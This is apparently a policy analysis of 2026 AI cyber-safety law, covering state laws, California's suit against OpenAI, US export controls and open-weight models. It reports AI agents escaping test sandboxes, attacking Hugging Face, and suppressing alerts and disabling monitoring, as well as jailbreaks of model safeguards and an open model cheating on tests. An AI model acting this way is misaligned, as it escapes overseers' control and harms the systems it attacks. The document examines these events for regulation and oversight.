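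KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, about the July break-in at Hugging Face, says that developers have to report only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is mostly right, but the fourth category of reportable incident does not require any harm. It excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability.

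OpenAI might still have had no duty to report the break-in, because exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deceptive. A later discovery fits the fourth category better. OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The public cannot easily find out whether OpenAI reported either event under SB 53, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will be anonymised.

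SB 53 also protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An employee who sees a model helping human hackers may not be able to report it as a catastrophic risk, but could report that the company is breaking its own framework. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

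The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, the EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's SB 53, but the governor and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer. Pozza, Scott and White say in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version aligns "some key definitions" with California's. The governor signed it in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, with definitions and thresholds that closely match those in both laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

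These comparisons suggest that all three laws leave out AI help to human hackers. The evidence is stronger for Illinois than for New York, whose law could match "some" definitions without matching the cyber clause. New York's incident rules do include California's category for models that deceive their developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows.

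The main differences concern deadlines, audits and penalties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 1, 2028 |
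| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A 72-hour reporting deadline is useful in a cyberattack because other organisations may be able to fix the same vulnerability before the attacker reaches them. But the deadline applies only to incidents the law covers. If New York and Illinois copied all of California's categories, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not have to be reported in those states either.

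New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a Californian company cannot avoid it just by training its models outside New York.

The Illinois audits address a criticism of California's law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. In Illinois, an independent auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check whether the developer followed its framework, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The developer then has 30 days to publish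 a summary and a redacted report.

Such an audit could help resolve disputes like the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. An auditor could examine OpenAI's internal records and report which reading the company had used before the dispute began. But an audit of compliance would not show whether the framework itself is strict enough, and a company with a very high cyber threshold could pass every year.

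### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an insecure environment without proper oversight. It also says that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

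The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public by promising strong monitoring and secure test environments that it did not have. Public nuisances interfere with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, quotes the state as saying that it is enforcing "California's consumer protection laws" and seeking to end a nuisance.

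The first claim could still rest partly on SB 53, because a violation of another law can count as an unlawful business practice. However, the penalties the state requested suggest that it is not suing directly under SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation from each defendant (the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC), far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

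SB 53 would have been awkward to use here. The agents attacked without human direction, which fits the cyber clause, but the known damage was far below $1 billion. The state would have had to rely on the risk of a much worse attack, or on a broken promise in OpenAI's framework. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, the state accuses OpenAI in its complaint of failing to provide the continuous monitoring described in its *Preparedness Framework*. But by July, OpenAI had designated a different document as its framework under SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can argue that the broken promise misled people, whichever document contained it.

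The older laws also offer more useful remedies. SB 53 provides only for financial penalties against developers that break their frameworks. In this suit, the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The $2,500 penalties may matter less, depending on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control were one violation, 80 would cost each defendant $200,000. If the court counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Headwaters Wire reported in the Hugging Face attack, each defendant would owe $44 million.

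The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control. If the state is right, its difficulty getting this information is a good argument for wider incident reporting under SB 53.

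OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals. The company also said it would keep working with the attorney general.

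Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests. Those incidents may help OpenAI show that such models are hard to contain, but they do not show that OpenAI monitored its own models adequately. OpenAI admitted that it had left some runs unmonitored, which supports the state's case.

The state's criticism of OpenAI for removing safeguards during testing is less convincing. Testers need to know what a model can do without safeguards, as the EU's Code recognises. OpenAI's more serious mistake was to test such a model without strong enough isolation and monitoring. The nuisance claim may also be difficult to prove because the known attacks harmed particular organisations, though the state argues that a future loss of control could endanger anything connected to the internet.

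OpenAI cannot defend itself just by showing that it complied with SB 53, because the law's duties add to those under other laws. If the state wins, developers will have to consider older laws on deception and public safety as well as their published frameworks. The gaps in SB 53 will matter more if the state loses.

### Attempts in Washington to override state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), and Illinois passed its law the following year. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override state laws within its constitutional powers (federal pre-emption). By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

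The states have also prepared for federal rules that would replace only some of their own. California's Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead, even if it does not require a report to California. In that case the state would lose some information, but it could still enforce the reporting duty because failing to follow the federal rule would violate California's law.

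New York similarly lets federal rules replace its incident reporting requirements, and Illinois also lets them replace its requirements for risk assessments and audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The federal rules must match all of these duties, so a federal law requiring only incident reports would not free developers from annual audits in Illinois.

Outright pre-emption would be a much bigger change. If Congress cancelled state duties without replacing them, developers would no longer have to publish frameworks under these laws or answer to state attorneys general for breaking them. California's suit against OpenAI relies on general business-practice and nuisance laws, so it might survive, depending on how broadly Congress wrote the override.

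A federal law modelled on SB 53 would keep most of the duties and give companies one set of rules. It would also apply the narrow cyber definition nationwide. If it pre-empted state law, states might no longer be able to broaden that definition to include AI help to human hackers.

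## US federal policy from reporting duties to review before release

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so federal rules on AI-enabled hacking have come from presidents and their agencies. The Biden administration required developers to report on their most powerful models. President Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office in January 2025 and generally opposed AI regulation. But in June 2026, his administration made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third.

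### Reporting duties under Biden's order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of its three examples was "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The others were helping non-experts with CBRN weapons and evading human control through deception.

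The cyber example required automation, so a model that only advised hackers did not clearly qualify. A model could qualify even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests.

The order also set a temporary compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a number California later adopted, because a model's hacking ability cannot be measured before the model exists. Developers above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any results on finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits.

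The reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. It did not let the government block a release, so a company could sell a model immediately after reporting that it was very good at writing exploits.

The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to require quarterly reports but had not finalized it.

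### Voluntary guidance and testing

During the Biden administration, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published two drafts of voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and January 2025. It recommends that developers predict how people could misuse a model, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, protect the model's weights, and delay release until the risk is under control. The second draft added an appendix on cyber misuse.

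The other was a testing centre within NIST. The Trump administration renamed the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models to test before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes new federal controls on AI. The institute supports a proposal that companies share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. The proposal would not require legislation. CAISI depends on developers' cooperation, as AISI does in Britain.

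### The June 2026 order

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 adopted a similar idea but gave the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials, and NIST has only a consulting role.

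Only a model's hacking ability counts toward the order's threshold. The order does not specify how much ability is required, and the tests are classified, so outsiders cannot compare the threshold with OpenAI's or Google's. The government shares the results with developers only where it considers this appropriate.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. If a company plans to give partners the model a month before the public release, the government could therefore see it two months before ordinary customers.

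An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony on May 21 after technology executives objected and Trump and his advisers had doubts. The order's shorter period is still enough for many tests. It is a maximum, and is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU's Code gives as a suitable minimum.

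The order also creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order's disclaimer of licensing is narrow. It states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement for new models, but another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system through this order anyway, because it cited no statute allowing one. The disclaimer therefore gave developers little protection against an agency that claimed that a statute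 gave it this power, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department early in the evening of June 12, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the letter ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign. It had disabled both models for everyone by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

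Anthropic said the letter gave no specific national security reason. David Sacks, previously Trump's chief AI adviser, gave one publicly. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. Officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about. It also said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same problem.

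The dispute was about marginal risk. If GPT-5.5 gave attackers the same help, withdrawing Fable would have protected very few people. If the jailbreak unlocked Fable's greater skill at writing exploits, the danger was real even though older models could find the same bugs. Without a public description of the jailbreak, outsiders cannot tell which side was right.

The order was also poorly suited to its stated reason. An order limited to foreign nationals would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak while locking out a hospital's security team in France. A jailbreak of Fable also does not explain the action against Mythos 5, which approved organisations were already using without Fable's safeguards. The government may have had a separate concern about foreigners' access to Mythos, but Sacks's explanation does not cover it.

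### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Rozenshtein describes the action as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Commerce had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

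The Commerce Department cited two authorities for its order. The first is a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is a poor basis for the order, which covered citizens of every foreign country and identified no military-intelligence use. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This provision fits a frontier model much better, but Commerce still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

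US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign employee the model weights would probably count, but an ordinary customer only sends prompts and gets answers, without receiving the weights. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

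The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay calls this unconvincing because the rules do not apply the same reasoning to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner inside the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

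Rozenshtein considers the legal theory more plausible, partly because individual answers might be exports. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some cyberattack tools are controlled. On this view, a working exploit that Fable wrote for a foreign user could require a licence. But this would justify blocking only those answers, not the whole model, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate them from harmless ones.

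On balance, the Harvard essay has the better argument about ordinary use. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued the government on June 23. Both models became available again eight days later, which made a ruling less urgent.

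Mythos 5 had come back in stages. Commerce first removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. For a short time, the government's list determined which organisations could give the model to their foreign staff. When Fable returned in July, Anthropic published details of its cyber safeguards that addressed the government's stated complaint, whether or not Commerce had made this a condition.

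### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the administration got a similar result from OpenAI without a legal order. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it started a preview for a small group of partners instead and said the government had requested this. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI made the change in consultation with the White House's science and cyber offices.

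Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. PYMNTS reports that the White House approved the participants, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) also describes government vetting. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating, which would not by itself have let officials decide who used the model.

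OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

The delay lasted 12 days, less than half of the 30 days in the June order. The framework under that order did not exist yet, and the agencies had until August 1 to design it. The administration had restricted three models by two methods before it finished its procedure for reviewing them.

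### Whether this is licensing in practice

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had reached the same conclusion in June, when the request to OpenAI suggested that the government was not just singling out Anthropic.

Under a licensing system, a company needs an authority's permission to release a product, and the authority can punish one that releases without it. The action against Anthropic fit this definition literally, because Commerce required a licence for two named models. The GPT-5.6 case fit it less directly, because no public rule required the permission OpenAI waited for, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused a request.

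Conner made this argument at length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the export controls served as an implicit threat behind every later request. He also pointed out that Biden's order, which Trump had condemned as a burden on innovation, had much lighter requirements.

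The administration responds that developers take part voluntarily. The June order states that it imposes no licensing requirement, and Sacks presented the export controls as a last resort against a company that would not fix a dangerous flaw. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI that centres on internal controls and independent audits. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets it as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

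The accord is weak evidence against Conner's view, because a government can accept voluntary commitments on audits and still hold up a release. Later releases are more relevant. Anthropic released new versions of Fable in September and November, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the administration was not stopping every highly capable model. But outsiders could not tell whether officials had approved these releases in private or whether no approval was needed.

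In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". If accurate, this would largely confirm Conner's claim, but VandeHei names no models beyond the cases already public and does not say who told him.

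What happened in June, and perhaps what has happened since, can thus fairly be called licensing, though calling it a licensing system is more doubtful. A normal licensing law sets out what standard applicants must meet, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's analysis of the June order, found no deadlines for the government's responses and little opportunity for a developer to challenge the decision that its model is covered. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic the worst version of licensing, because it came after the release and followed no agreed test.

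Informality let officials act within days on a new jailbreak, while a statute written in 2025 might have protected the wrong thing. But it also prevents anyone from checking whether officials treat companies equally. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when Commerce acted, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Even if the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, the lack of a published standard makes it hard to rule out that hostility influenced the decision.

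### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the beginning of August but decided to keep it secret (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Conner's October article lists basic questions that were still open: which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

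How the framework treats sharing with foreign governments matters to allies because Britain's AISI also tests American models before release. The EU's ENISA had access to both GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 by September, so the framework evidently does not stop all sharing. It could still delay access or limit which version a foreign tester gets.

Some secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities the agency fears most. These risks do not justify keeping the deadlines, the appeal process or the method for choosing trusted partners secret. Conner warns, for example, that an administration could give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but if the procedure is unpublished, the party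 denied access might never find out. Several senators have asked the administration for information about the framework.

### When the danger is a discovery

Most federal measures in 2026 tried to control who could use a model. Such controls would not have helped with a problem OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) described in a joint statement on December 5. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No customer had misused a model, and the researchers would still know about the weaknesses even if the models stayed private.

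According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not threaten the public immediately or affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies did not say which older methods are affected. They had reported the findings to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

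Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. By his account, Google had made similar but lesser progress, and the companies thought they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work.

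On December 8, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA disputed the claim that it had asked for a pause. The companies' statement does not mention such a request, but it seems to respond to one when it cites cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Two separate news reports make it likely that officials asked for some kind of restraint, but exactly what they asked for remains uncertain.

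The official warnings were not entirely consistent either. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). They may be compatible, since a weakness can be serious before anyone can exploit it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements on December 5, after a week of confusing warnings.

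A mathematical weakness in an encryption method is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw. The makers of SQLite could repair their database engine with one patch, but a weak method may be built into millions of products from thousands of suppliers, and each has to switch to a different one. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected their switch to take several more years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many organisations with fewer engineers will take longer.

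Whether a pause would help depends on how rivals would otherwise learn of the weaknesses. If rivals would find them independently, stopping American research gives defenders no extra time and leaves them knowing less about which systems to replace first. If rivals would steal the findings, doing less research in fewer places leaves less to steal. The reported request for a small, closely supervised team makes more sense than a complete stop, because it would reduce the risk of theft and still let defenders learn how bad the problem is.

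The June order has no procedure for such a case. Its tests measure what a model can do, and its clearinghouse handles flaws in software. It does not require developers to report dangerous discoveries, so the government depended on the companies to volunteer the information. Even the reporting duty in Biden's order might not have covered this case, because the results it specifically required were about software vulnerabilities and exploits.

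The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop the models they sell and those they use internally from helping anyone devise new ways to break common encryption methods. These safeguards will be difficult to design because cryptographers test a method by trying to break it, so a model blocked from attacking encryption also cannot help show that a new method is secure.

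### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give federal control a clearer legal basis, though they differ on what they would control. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. This would remove much of the doubt about whether Commerce could restrict a model like Fable. But the bill would not require developers to test a model's hacking ability or add safeguards, and it would do nothing about American criminals. Commerce would still have to decide which models to control, because in 2025 it rescinded the Biden-era rule that had put model weights on the export control list.

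The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to a licensing law. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not deploy a model without doing so. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The dangers the bill lists include weaponisation by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure, both of which could involve hacking. But it sets no threshold for cyber capability, so the duty would be the same for a large model with little hacking ability as for one that finds zero-days, and might not cover a smaller specialised model.

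Conner describes two newer proposals, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with frontier risks and the president's power over models. He wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only if it discloses the restriction and the developer can challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overrule the restriction.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. For cyber-capable models, such a law would require agreement on who tests them and what result justifies a ban. The June order leaves both questions to a classified process. Congress has little time to settle them, because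 its current session ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

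## China's frameworks and the problem of open-weight models

American officials could take Claude Fable 5 off the market in one evening because customers could reach it only through services that Anthropic could switch off. They could not do this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in August 2026. Chinese developers now make the open-weight models that are best at hacking, so China's rules for them matter well beyond China.

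### How Chinese documents classify hacking

The broadest Chinese document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. Version 1.0, from 2024, separates risks in the technology itself from risks in how people use it, and puts cyberattacks in the second group. It lists automated attacks, vulnerability searches, password cracking, malware and phishing emails. The EU's definition is much narrower, since it covers only large-scale and sophisticated attacks. But TC260's list sets no level of model capability at which a developer has to act.

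Version 2.0, from September 2025, builds on the first version. It responds to the spread of open-source models, adds the use of AI for CBRN weapons and introduces a rubric for grading risks (Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). It also makes technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. The government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies. A state newspaper calls it a guideline (Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*), and ignoring it does not in itself break a law.

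China also has a national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect in November 2025. The title is the name of a series of standards and does not mean that this one is about AI hacking. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. The standard sets basic safety requirements for companies that offer a service, so it does little about someone who downloads a model and runs it privately.

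The closest Chinese counterpart to OpenAI's or Google's framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published it in July 2025. Its red line marks an intolerable risk, and its yellow line gives early warning. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should add safeguards and control the release. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

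The laboratory tests both how much a model helps a human attacker and whether it can attack alone. It measures help to attackers with short challenges in skills such as web intrusion, reverse engineering and cryptography. Its first technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), found that no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. Version 1.5 of the report (2026) expanded PACEbench, the laboratory's benchmark of autonomous attacks, to 32 environments and added an exercise in which one AI repeatedly attacks a system while another repairs it.

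The reassuring result of July 2025 is out of date, because Chinese models have since completed whole attacks on simulated networks. If such a model is past the yellow line, its developer should control its release under the framework, which is very hard to reconcile with publishing the weights.

### What happens to a developer's duties

Z.ai controlled the release of GLM-5.3 only briefly. It announced the model on August 14 and at first limited it to trusted partners (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). After two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security firms, it published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute them almost freely (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). During those two weeks, Z.ai could have closed a suspicious account or withdrawn the model. Once the weights were public, it could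 do so only for people using its own service.

GLM-5.3's refusals were weak from the start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in stressing the difference. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's 13 attack scenarios (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Better refusals would not have solved the problem, since further training can remove them.

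AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that classifiers, monitoring and bans all depend on controlling access. A developer therefore loses these safeguards once copies of its model are in circulation. Several legal duties then have little effect. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, but a developer that never sees the attacker's requests will rarely discover an incident. The European Commission can order a company to recall a model, but the company cannot delete other people's copies.

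For open-weight models, the duties that still work are those that apply before release, mainly testing the model and deciding whether to publish it. A developer that misjudges a closed model can add a filter the next day, but it cannot reliably fix the same mistake once a model's weights are public.

Hosting companies could provide one other control, because these models are so large. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs about 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many criminals would therefore have to use a hosting company, which could check accounts and screen requests much as OpenAI does. This would not stop a government or a rich criminal gang with its own servers. The American and European rules on frontier models are also mostly aimed at developers, not hosts.

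### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching an open-weight model with the earlier closed model that scored about the same. In July 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In attacks on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer cyber ranges than short tasks.

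The American testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. It rated the model's overall ability as level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was further behind in overall ability than in hacking.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps and finished once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models 28.5. Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution with any of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so with 20 on average.

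Distillation may explain that weakness, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, because Chinese developers cannot train their models on answers that American safeguards block. If so, closed developers have a good reason to keep blocking exploit requests even when an open-weight model will answer them. But only a month later, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, so either Z.ai found another way to teach the skill or the safeguards did not slow it down much.

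In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview scored 165, so the claim that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, looks exaggerated. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

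Epoch AI's figure shows a longer lag for open-weight models than AISI's, partly because the two organisations measure it differently. Epoch AI compared GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model available in October, with closed models from March and April. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the lag would be only four or five months if measured from release to release, as AISI does.

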